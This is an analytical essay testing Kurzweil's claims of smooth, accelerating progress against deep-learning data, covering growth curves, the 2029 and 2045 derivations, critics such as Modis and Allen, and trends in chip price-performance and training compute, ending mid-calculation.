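# Smooth accelerating returns in deep learning: the evidence for and against, and what it implies for singularity dates

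## Growth curves and the claims to be tested

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology changes too fast for people to follow. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects it by 2045. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technologies that help build their successors improve exponentially or faster, so that progress follows a smooth curve that forecasters can extrapolate. His main evidence at the time was the falling price of computation. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, has since provided a second body of evidence, and the question is whether it supports his argument.

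That question contains three claims, and each can be true or false without the others. The first is that progress is smooth, meaning that measurements lie close enough to a simple curve for early ones to predict later ones. The second is that progress is accelerating, and the third is that it leads to a singularity. A car that brakes evenly to a halt moves smoothly but does not speed up. A field that advances through rare breakthroughs, with shorter and shorter gaps between them, accelerates without being smooth. A colony of bacteria grows both smoothly and ever faster for a while, but stops growing once it fills its dish.

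### Five growth curves

Whether growth seems to accelerate depends on the chart's scale. Equal distances up an ordinary chart represent equal amounts added, while on a logarithmic chart they represent multiplication by the same factor, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 1 to 10. Kurzweil gives the internet as an example. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public did not notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, which was hard to miss. The later rise is a thousand times taller on an ordinary chart, but the two rises look identical on a logarithmic chart because each is a fourfold increase in two years.

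Five curves matter for the argument. In the formulas, y is the quantity that grows, t is time and ^ marks a power.

| Curve | Formula | On a logarithmic chart | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Rises, then flattens more and more | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last |
| Exponential | y = a · 2^(t/d) | Straight line | Constant (d) |
| Double-exponential | y = a · g^(h^t), with g and h above 1 | Bends upward, finite at every date | Shrinks towards zero |
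| Hyperbolic | y = k / (T − t)^p | Bends upward and becomes vertical at date T | Shrinks, and reaches zero at T |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Starts straight, bends over, ends flat at the ceiling K | Nearly constant at first, then longer; no doubling beyond half of K |

An exponential curve accelerates in a weak sense, in that each year adds more than the year before, but its doubling time stays constant. Growth accelerates in a stronger sense when the doubling time shrinks. This is called superexponential growth, and it includes both double-exponential and hyperbolic curves. Of these three curves, only the hyperbolic has a finite-time singularity, a specific date at which the formula reaches infinity.

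Suppose that some measure of AI skill takes a year to double, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 1 year, then 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. The first n doublings take 10 × (1 − 0.9^n) years. Seven doublings, a factor of 128, take about 5.2 years, and twenty-two doublings, a factor of about four million, take 9.0 years. The total is less than ten years for any n, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. (The points lie on a hyperbolic curve with T = 10 and p of about 6.6.) With a constant doubling time of one year, the measure doubles ten times in ten years, a factor of 1,024, and remains finite at every later date.

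The date in this example is very sensitive to the rate of shrinkage. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the limit moves from ten years to twenty, and at 1% it moves to a hundred. The rate is also hard to estimate from early data. The first three doublings take 2.71 years in the example and 3 years at a constant pace, a gap of about three and a half months that ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

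A shrinking doubling time is also not enough by itself to produce a singularity at a finite date. If successive doublings took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would still grow slowly without limit, so only finitely many doublings would happen before any given date. The double-exponential curve behaves in roughly this way, so it stays finite at every date, however steep it gets.

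The early part of a logistic curve, the usual example of an S-curve, is hard to distinguish from an exponential. Long before the midpoint m, the term e^(−r(t − m)) in the denominator is so much larger than the 1 added to it that the curve is almost exactly K · e^(r(t − m)), a plain exponential. When the logistic curve has reached a given share of its ceiling, it lies below the matching exponential by that same share, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower. Somebody who can measure a technology only to within 10 or 20% therefore has little chance of telling from early data whether there is a ceiling, let alone where it is.

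### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician and computer pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. The remark is one sentence in a long obituary, with no formula, date or mention of thinking machines.

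The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965). He opened by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

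Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware. He noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He expected the smooth hardware trend to lead to an abrupt event that would come unannounced, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

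Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. But he argues that another method takes over as each one nears its limit, so the chain of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth. He counted five such methods in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and fitted a double exponential to them. He said explicitly that this curve has no finite-time singularity, because growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". He uses "singularity" to mean the part of the curve that would look nearly vertical to people with present-day minds.

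An exponential curve never becomes vertical. It grows by the same factor in every period, and the point where it seems to take off depends on how the axes are scaled. Even a double exponential, whose growth rate itself increases, has no point where it turns vertical. A singularity date therefore has to come from something other than the curve's shape, and Kurzweil bases his on comparisons with the computing power of human brains.

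By 2010 the word "singularity" covered several ideas. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separated a loose sense, in which ever more rapid change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He took the core sense to be Good's intelligence explosion, which lies between the two and doesn't require anything to become infinite. His example of the strict sense also gives a reason why growth might be hyperbolic. In it, machines design their own successors. Each round of design takes two years as the designing machine experiences time, and each new machine runs twice as fast as its designer. In calendar time the rounds take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years.

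Chalmers added that the known laws of physics forbid endless repetition, so a formula with a finite-time singularity must fail before its date. But he saw no reason to think that human thought is near the physical limits, so the process could go far beyond human thought before the formula failed.

### Deep learning in outline

Kurzweil and Chalmers both recognised that cheap hardware does not produce intelligence by itself. Kurzweil called brain-scale computing power necessary but not sufficient, and thought the most promising way to get the software was to reverse-engineer the brain. Chalmers considered software the bigger bottleneck. He wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he distrusted forecasts from hardware trends for that reason. Deep learning matters to the argument because it is a general procedure for turning computation into skill, which makes it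 at least possible to measure a link between chip prices and machine abilities.

A deep-learning model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training sets the weights. For a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of text and has the network predict the next word or word fragment. It compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with more text, up to trillions of words. Programmers don't write the resulting skills by hand. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

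Researchers test trained models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. Most scores cannot go above 100%, so the scores of a series of improving models will flatten out near the top, even if the models' underlying ability is still growing as fast as ever.

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text, then tuning them in a shorter stage. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1. Its training included large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader checks the answers, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Models trained this way work through long intermediate steps before answering, and they tend to do better with more computation for those steps. Developers could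 therefore also improve results by spending more computation on reinforcement learning or on running the finished model. A trend line that runs through 2024 thus covers two ways of making models, and a steeper rise afterwards could be the start of a new S-curve on top of the old one rather than a lasting change in the doubling time.

### What would count for or against each claim

Smoothness is the easiest of the three claims to test. A forecaster fits a curve to the data up to a certain date, then checks whether later models land near its extension. A match is stronger evidence if the forecaster published the curve in advance. Sudden jumps and long stalls are evidence against smoothness. So, in part, is an average that rises evenly while individual tasks within it go from impossible to routine in one generation of models. Even a perfect fit would not show whether there is a ceiling, since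 a logistic curve is as smooth as an exponential.

Acceleration in the strong sense requires doubling times that shrink over several periods in a row, measured by the same metric throughout. A constant doubling time would refute the strong sense but not the weak one. A single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one, which looks like two straight lines with a kink on a logarithmic chart, isn't enough either, because one switch is no reason to expect another. If doubling times shrank because companies raised their spending faster and faster, the acceleration will probably last only as long as they can keep doing so.

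Skill, unlike dollars or arithmetic operations, has no natural unit, so changing the scoring formula can turn a straight line into an exponential curve or the reverse. Acceleration in a capability score is therefore informative only to the extent that the score is tied to something outside the test, such as hours of human work.

Testing the singularity claim requires evidence about what drives progress as well as the shape of its growth curve. A working feedback loop, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI and each improvement shortens the wait for the next, would support the claim. If AI systems came to do most of that work and progress went no faster than before, that would be serious evidence against it. Vinge expected that, if no singularity was on the way, hardware performance would begin levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate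 the increasingly complex work of chip design. Change too fast for people to follow should also be visible outside the laboratories, for instance in economic growth far above its usual rate, but "too fast to follow" has no agreed threshold, which makes the claim hard to define precisely. A few years of shrinking doubling times would not settle the question, because they would fit a hyperbolic curve, a double exponential that never reaches infinity, and the ordinary replacement of one S-curve by a steeper one.

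## How Kurzweil derived 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil made his fullest case in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its appendix gives equations for the growth of computing power. He derived the date 2045 separately, in the third chapter, by comparing computing power with human brains. The date 2029 also depends on a forecast about neuroscience.

### The equations

The appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), starts from two quantities. V is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

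V = c1 · W

dW/dt = c2 · V

Here dW/dt is the knowledge gained per unit of time, and c1 and c2 are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1 · c2 · W. Because W grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially: W = W0 · e^(c1 · c2 · t), where W0 is the starting value. V grows exponentially at the same rate.

Kurzweil's data did not have a constant pace. By his count, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2005. He therefore added spending on computation, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending times computing power:

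N = c3 · e^(c4 · t)

dW/dt = c2 · N · V = c1 · c2 · c3 · e^(c4 · t) · W

W = W0 · exp((c1 · c2 · c3 / c4) · e^(c4 · t))

The result is a double exponential, which stays finite at every date. Kurzweil also derived a double exponential by assuming that knowledge, W, benefits from a network effect and so grows at a rate of roughly W · log W.

He also looked at formulas in which W reaches infinity in a finite time. This happens if dW/dt = W^a and a is above 1, and he noted that even a = 2 is enough. He rejected these formulas because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far matched a double exponential. The appendix leaves out values of a below 1, for which doubling times get longer and longer. With a = 1/2, W grows only as the square of time. Exponential growth is the borderline case, a = 1, so small errors in a on either side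 lead to very different futures. Kurzweil considered his assumption conservative, since independent innovations multiply each other's effects. But later discoveries may be harder to make than earlier ones, and the appendix doesn't measure which effect is stronger.

The assumption about spending matters just as much. Kurzweil's equations make spending, N, depend only on time, yet he also holds that better technology makes the economy grow. If N rose in proportion to W, then dW/dt would be proportional to W^2, and the model would have the finite-time singularity that he rejected.

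For the actual numbers he fitted a curve to twentieth-century machines, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and ten months in 2030. The equations imply a much faster fall, because they make the growth rate of knowledge proportional to spending, so a tenfold rise in spending cuts the doubling time to a tenth. Kurzweil expected yearly spending to rise from $100 billion in 2005 to $1 trillion by 2030, which would cut the doubling time to about six weeks. Either extra spending produces far less progress than the equations assume, or something else caused the historical acceleration.

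### The calculation of 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil began by estimating the brain's computation at 10^19 calculations per second, multiplying about 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each, 10^2 signals per second per connection and 10^3 calculations per signal. He judged that a thousandth of this, 10^16, would be enough to reproduce what the brain does, because a simulation need not copy every detail inside each neuron. At that rate, ten billion people, a round figure for humanity, perform a combined 10^26 calculations per second.

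| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 (10^20 with specialised chips and computers linked over the internet) | 10^26 |
| World spending on computation per year | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| Computing power added per year | 10^26 to 10^29 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains | 1 to 1,000 times | 1 billion times |

Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to have a billionfold advantage over human brains. He ruled out the early 2030s because machines would then only equal human brains, which he did not consider a profound expansion of intelligence.

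The 2045 date depends heavily on Kurzweil's choice of a billionfold advantage over all human brains as the threshold for the singularity. With $1 trillion of spending a year, his fitted curve has machines equal to all human brains in 2026, with a thousandfold advantage in 2034, a millionfold one in 2042 and a billionfold one in 2049. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found no reason why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil agreed with his critic, the writer Kevin Kelly, that the singularity "is not a discrete event", which makes 2045 a label for one point on a continuous curve.

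AI Impacts also noted that the calculation compares all living human brains with the computers built in one year, when it should count all the computers running. The group thought this made little difference, because computers last only a few years.

The book's numbers are also not fully consistent. In the appendix, $1,000 buys the power of all human brains around 2049, not in the mid-2040s. The appendix also puts current spending at a trillion dollars a year, while chapter 3 puts it at a little over a hundred billion. Getting from 10^17 in the early 2030s to 10^26 by 2045 would take a doubling about every five months, much faster than the fitted curve. Starting from 10^20 would take a doubling about every eight months, which is close to the curve, so the conservative figure for the 2030s and the aggressive one for the 2040s seem to come from different projections. The Long Now Foundation's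 *Kurzweil's Law* (2005) summarises a talk from the same year as the book, in which Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to exceed a brain a thousandfold by 2030. That would be 10^19, a hundred times the book's figure of 10^17 for the early 2030s.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that such errors hardly matter, because even orders of magnitude shift the dates by only a few years. That is true on his own curve, but only because its doubling times keep shrinking. If a brain needs 10^19 calculations per second instead of 10^16, the billionfold date moves from 2049 to about 2055. Had the doubling time stayed at its 2000 value of 14 months, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second in about 2066, and with two-year doublings it would take until about 2110. Since 2005, hardware has improved more slowly than the fitted curve predicts.

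### 2029 and the complexity brake

Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. He based the hardware half of the forecast on the same curve, which projects that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computation around 2023. For the software half, he argued that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year, and that working models of brain regions followed close behind the data. An early example was a program by the researcher Lloyd Watts that imitated part of the human hearing system. Kurzweil expected models of the remaining regions in time for machines to pass the test by the end of the 2020s, and he placed a bet that they would.

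AI Impacts observed that Kurzweil never expressed this software progress in years or compared it with the pace of hardware. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil had confused collecting data with understanding it, and that understanding was growing only linearly.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a similar point in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get human-level software, which were to understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought the first was unlikely by 2045 unless science accelerated hugely, and they expected it to slow down instead because of what they called the "complexity brake". In the passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that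 the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In the equations, the brake pushes *a* below 1.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. The argument most relevant to the brake concerns the genome. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but most of it is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. Because the genome contains the brain's initial design, he argued, that design can't be more complicated than a medium-sized piece of software. For example, the genome describes the wiring pattern of the cerebellum once, and growth repeats it billions of times. On his account, the rest of an adult brain's complexity comes from growth and experience.

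This answers Allen's objection about the size of the brain's design, but not about the difficulty of finding it. A short program can take a very long time to discover, and biologists have the whole genome but still cannot work out from it how the brain works.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, disputed a different premise, that the singularity needs a theory of the brain. He argued that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand, and he had brain scans in mind. Deep learning has since supported the general point in another way, because training produces skills that nobody can yet fully explain. This approach is closest to Allen's third way, building from scratch. It weakens both Allen's claim that advanced software must wait for a science of cognition and, equally, Kurzweil's account of where the software would come from. Today's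 language models draw very little on brain scanning, so if 2029 turns out to be roughly right, it will be for a reason that was not part of Kurzweil's 2005 derivation.

### Successive paradigms

Even by Kurzweil's own account, the hardware curve needs a new computing method from time to time to continue. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. His candidate for the next paradigm, the sixth, was three-dimensional molecular circuitry, probably built from carbon nanotubes. In the 2001 essay, he answered the standard objection that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits once they exhaust the food in a new habitat. He wrote that technology's resources are different because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and because human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options.

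The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and that nobody could name a calculator from about 1901 with better price-performance (computation per dollar) than the devices of 2001. His reply is a good defense of the past trend but a weak basis for a law. Five paradigms give only four transitions, all in one industry, and the argument provides no way to predict when the next will come. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected more broadly that Kurzweil sees the same exponential in everything from economic output to the number of mobile phones, although the curves cover only brief periods.

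The physicist Theodore Modis made the most developed case for a ceiling in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argued that natural growth follows a logistic curve, because its rate depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. He put the point where the curve visibly departs from an exponential at 13% of the ceiling, and argued that a process that has covered less than a tenth or so of its range is too small to affect society seriously. A trend that is already transforming society but still looks exponential should therefore have only a factor of about 7 to 14 left to grow.

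The lower limit is the weak part of Modis's argument. He supported it with the vulnerability of tree seedlings and the examples of American oil production, transistor counts and world population, but the logistic formula doesn't rule out a technology changing society at a millionth of its ceiling. Kurzweil placed the ceiling very far away, citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a kilogram of matter could perform up to about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Modis thought demand would run out long before technology reached its physical limits, as demand for faster cars and thinner pocket calculators had.

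His own forecasts show how hard it is to predict from early data where growth will level off. In about 1988 he correctly projected that AIDS would level off at just over 2% of American deaths. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population, but by the early 2020s about two-thirds of the world was online.

Modis (2011) also addressed the succession of paradigms in *There Will Be No Singularity*. He agreed that a new S-curve may start where an old one ends, but held that periods of slow growth separate them and that the small curves add up to a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. In his model, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter towards both ends. Paradigms that succeed each other ever faster can therefore be a sign that growth is nearing its ceiling, whereas Kurzweil reads them as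 acceleration.

American oil illustrates both men's points. Annual output peaked in 1970 and did not pass that peak until 2018, when a new method, fracking, had raised production enough. For microchips, Modis predicted a lull of about twenty years, ending around 2030. Deep learning advanced rapidly during that period, largely on graphics chips rather than the Intel processors he had plotted.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that the common versions of the law had not held over the preceding decades, and that people had stretched an observation about chip manufacturing to cover processor speed, the economics of computing and even social development. The quoted doubling time had changed from one year in 1965 to 18 months and two years in later versions. Kurzweil defended exponential growth in a 2003 reply. He considered transistor counts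 the wrong measure, since speed per dollar also reflects improvements in chip design.

Tuomi's criticism does little to weaken the claim that computing improved at a steady percentage rate, because growth can be exponential even when its doubling time is disputed. It is a stronger objection to the double exponential, which depends entirely on the doubling time shortening from three years to two to one. Kurzweil had only 49 machines from which to measure that change across a whole century.

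### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's broadest claim is that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His evidence for this is a chart of major events from the origin of life to the internet. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

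A straight line of this kind can result from how people choose events. If someone lists one milestone from ten years ago, one from a hundred, one from a thousand and so on, each gap is 90% of the older event's age and the chart is perfectly straight. Such a list only requires people to find about as many memorable events in the last hundred years as in the nine hundred before. A compiler in 1900 with the same habit would have drawn the same line, ending in 1900. Taken literally, the line has the gaps shrinking to nothing at the date of the chart itself, so it cannot yield a date of 2045. Combining many lists removes individual compilers' quirks but not a bias they share.

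The data came largely from Modis, who described their flaws himself. He had combined 302 events from fifteen timelines, only twelve of them independent, into 28 standard milestones. One timeline came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. He then assumed that all milestones are equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Together, the assumption and the definition automatically make shorter gaps mean more change.

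Extending the series produced two forecasts. An exponential fit, with each gap between milestones a little under half as long as the one before, put new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinite change by about 2023. A logistic fit put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update with twenty more years of data, Modis reported that none of the exponential fit's early milestones had appeared. He suggested that the logistic fit's milestone around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology. The exponential forecast of infinite change has failed. It is harder to judge whether any single milestone has appeared, because there is no rule for deciding whether, say, deep learning counts as one. Modis also wondered whether the whole acceleration might be an effect of memory, since older events fade.

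Some of the acceleration is surely real, since farming, writing and industry did follow one another at shrinking intervals. But a hand-picked list of events is a poor way to measure how fast the intervals shrank.

### What the 2024 sequel changed

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. According to the publisher's summary, Kurzweil expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade and people to connect their brains directly to it by 2045. The summary puts the gain in human intelligence at "a millionfold", whereas Kurzweil had earlier spoken of a billionfold gain from merging with machines, in a remark quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). If a millionfold gain is the new threshold, the curve fitted in 2005 would bring the date forward by about seven years, while slower hardware would push it back.

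## Computing power: price, spending and efficiency

Kurzweil's dates depend on computation getting cheaper at an ever faster rate. On his 2005 curve, the amount of computation that $1,000 buys is doubling every 11 months by 2024. Researchers have measured the actual rate many times, though on different machines and with different definitions of a calculation.

### Price-performance, period by period

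AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long series. In 2001 the economist William Nordhaus measured the performance of a century and a half of machines in one unit, a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. He found that computation per dollar had grown by an average of 55% a year since 1940, but by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by about 80% a year after 1980. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a related series to 2014. Before the 1940s, their series shows a tenfold gain about every twenty years, while Nordhaus's shows a slight decline. From 2000 to 2014, theirs shows growth of 77% a year. The two series share much of their early data, so their agreement after 1940 is weaker evidence than it seems.

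Progress then slowed. AI Impacts found that graphics chips, the cheapest source of computation at the time, improved between 2011 and 2017 at a rate that would take 10 to 16 years to increase performance per dollar tenfold. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, has figures for the years since 2023. It divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, corrected for inflation, and found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

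| Period | Series | Measured doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's curve at mid-period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1940s | Muehlhauser and Rieber | about 6 | 3.4 |
| 1960s and 1970s | Nordhaus | more than 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1980–2001 | Nordhaus | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2000–2014 | Muehlhauser and Rieber | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2011–2017 | AI Impacts | 3.0 to 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The measured doubling times fell until about 2000, as Kurzweil said, and have been longer in both periods since 2011. The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Muehlhauser and Rieber's series seems to cover only general-purpose processors, while the last two rows cover graphics and AI chips. But comparing single products supports the latest rate. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and does about 200 times as much work, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective.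 That is again 49% a year over nine years, with no sign that the doubling time is shrinking.

Progress is less even from quarter to quarter. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster who looked at only one of these periods could have concluded either that the trend had ended or that it was back on Kurzweil's curve, depending on the period.

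Some of the gain on AI chips also comes from less precise arithmetic. Neural networks tolerate heavily rounded numbers, so Nvidia added circuits that work with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that performance doubles every 1.44 years for 16-bit operations and every 1.69 years for 32-bit operations. Halving the number of bits can double the operations per second without better transistors, but only four more halvings are possible, from 16 bits down to 1. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying each operation by its number of bits. Kurzweil's curve has no such correction, so comparing recent chips with it overstates their progress.

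### The shortfall against the 2005 curve

According to *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, and that speed is Kurzweil's figure for one human brain. In *Long Live AI* (2005), which The Kurzweil Library reprinted from *Forbes*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020, based on the semiconductor industry's projections.

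*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a commentary for the book's twentieth anniversary, cites Kurzweil's own data to put the true figure for 2023 about a hundred times lower. That is about right, judging by the latest data point Kurzweil gave the radio programme Science Friday when discussing his 2024 book. He put it at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000, which is about 75 times too low. If the curve was in 2005 dollars, adjusting for inflation reduces the gap to a factor of about 50. Kurzweil also told the programme that the total gain since 1939 was 75-quadrillionfold, which does not match his other numbers and would imply about 525 billion per dollar. That would still be too low by a factor of about 19, or about 12 after the same inflation adjustment.

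The gap between Kurzweil's curve and actual chips has grown since 2023. At the end of 2025, the average AI chip delivered about 1.75 × 10^14 eight-bit calculations per second for $1,000, according to Epoch AI. The best, Google's TPU v6e, delivered about 4.5 × 10^14, but that figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside customer would pay. Kurzweil's curve had reached 10^17 by then, roughly 230 times the best chip and nearly 600 times the average. From early 2023 to late 2025, the curve rose almost ninefold, while the chips people bought improved 2.5-fold.

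The book's more cautious forecast, 10^17 for $1,000 in the early 2030s, is also behind schedule. If Kurzweil's 2023 figure grows by 49% a year, it reaches 10^17 around 2040 and a little under 10^18 by 2045. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10^15 to 10^16 as much more likely for 2045, assuming roughly the slow growth of 2011 to 2017. On either projection, the 10^26 in Kurzweil's calculation of the singularity date is at least a hundred million times too high.

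Kurzweil has since told Science Friday that price-performance is "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", whereas his 2005 curve bends upward on such a graph. His figures for 1939 and 2023 give an average doubling time of about 19 months. If that rate continued, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second in about 2084.

### The case for a superexponential century

Some people who plot the same data still see an upward bend. They explain the recent slowdown with Kurzweil's argument about successive S-curves. They say that measurements over five or ten years cover only one computing method, and that graphics chips may be near the flat end of their S-curve while chips designed only for neural networks are at the start of theirs. On a chart from 1900 to 2023, the latest machines still appear to lie near the upward-bending curve. They add that anyone who assumed a constant doubling time during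 the past century would have underestimated progress, and that mass production and competition can cut prices even when chips improve slowly.

The chart's appearance is weak evidence because its vertical axis covers about nineteen factors of ten, from 10^-5 calculations per second for $1,000 in 1900 to 10^14 in 2023. A hundredfold miss takes up about a tenth of the height and is easy to mistake for ordinary scatter. The forecasting record is also more mixed than the argument implies. Someone in 2000 who extended the previous two decades' 80% annual growth from the curve's value for that year would have forecast a 2023 value more than ten times too high.

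The argument about new methods and lower prices is harder to dismiss, because nobody can rule out a better kind of chip. Google's TPU v6e already offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But much of that advantage may come from leaving out the profit margin, which lowers prices only once. To shorten the doubling time for decades, chipmakers would need a new source of improvement every few years. The two readings will soon be easy to tell apart, because Kurzweil's curve rises about 260-fold between 2023 and 2030, while growth of 49% a year gives a 16-fold rise.

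### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Training compute has grown far faster than price-performance. In *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated set of charts, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

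This growth has been smooth. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in May 2020, with about 3 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI showed in 2024 that fourfold annual growth from there would reach 10^25 by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. It estimates that training the two models took 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. The computation used to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, implies 4.3-fold annual growth since Gemini Ultra, compared with 4.2-fold between GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra. The fourfold rate came partly from the models it was meant to predict, so the 2024 comparison was not a true forecast. Using only data from before GPT-3, the same method would have given anything from threefold to sevenfold growth a year.

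The 2024 study also tested for acceleration. The researchers fitted several kinds of curve to the ten largest models at each date and repeated the fits on 1,000 random resamplings of the data. A hyperbolic curve never fitted better than a plain exponential. Growth instead slowed around 2018, to about fourfold a year. The researchers tentatively suggest that early deep-learning experiments used much less computing power than was available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Growth in language models' training compute also slowed around 2020. It had been much faster until then because language models were catching up with the largest models of other kinds. The result was less clear for notable models of all sizes. The hyperbolic curve fitted better in 24% of those resamplings, and the researchers could not rule out acceleration.

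A developer can train with more computation by using faster chips, more chips or a longer run. Epoch AI estimated each factor from 63 frontier models released since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 33% |

(The shares are on a logarithmic scale, because the factors multiply.) Only the first factor is purely technical, and even there the buyer often pays more for the faster chip. To separate money from technology, one has to divide by cost. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year in *Trends in AI*, against the fivefold growth in computation:

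5 = 3.5 × 1.43

log 3.5 / log 5 = 0.78

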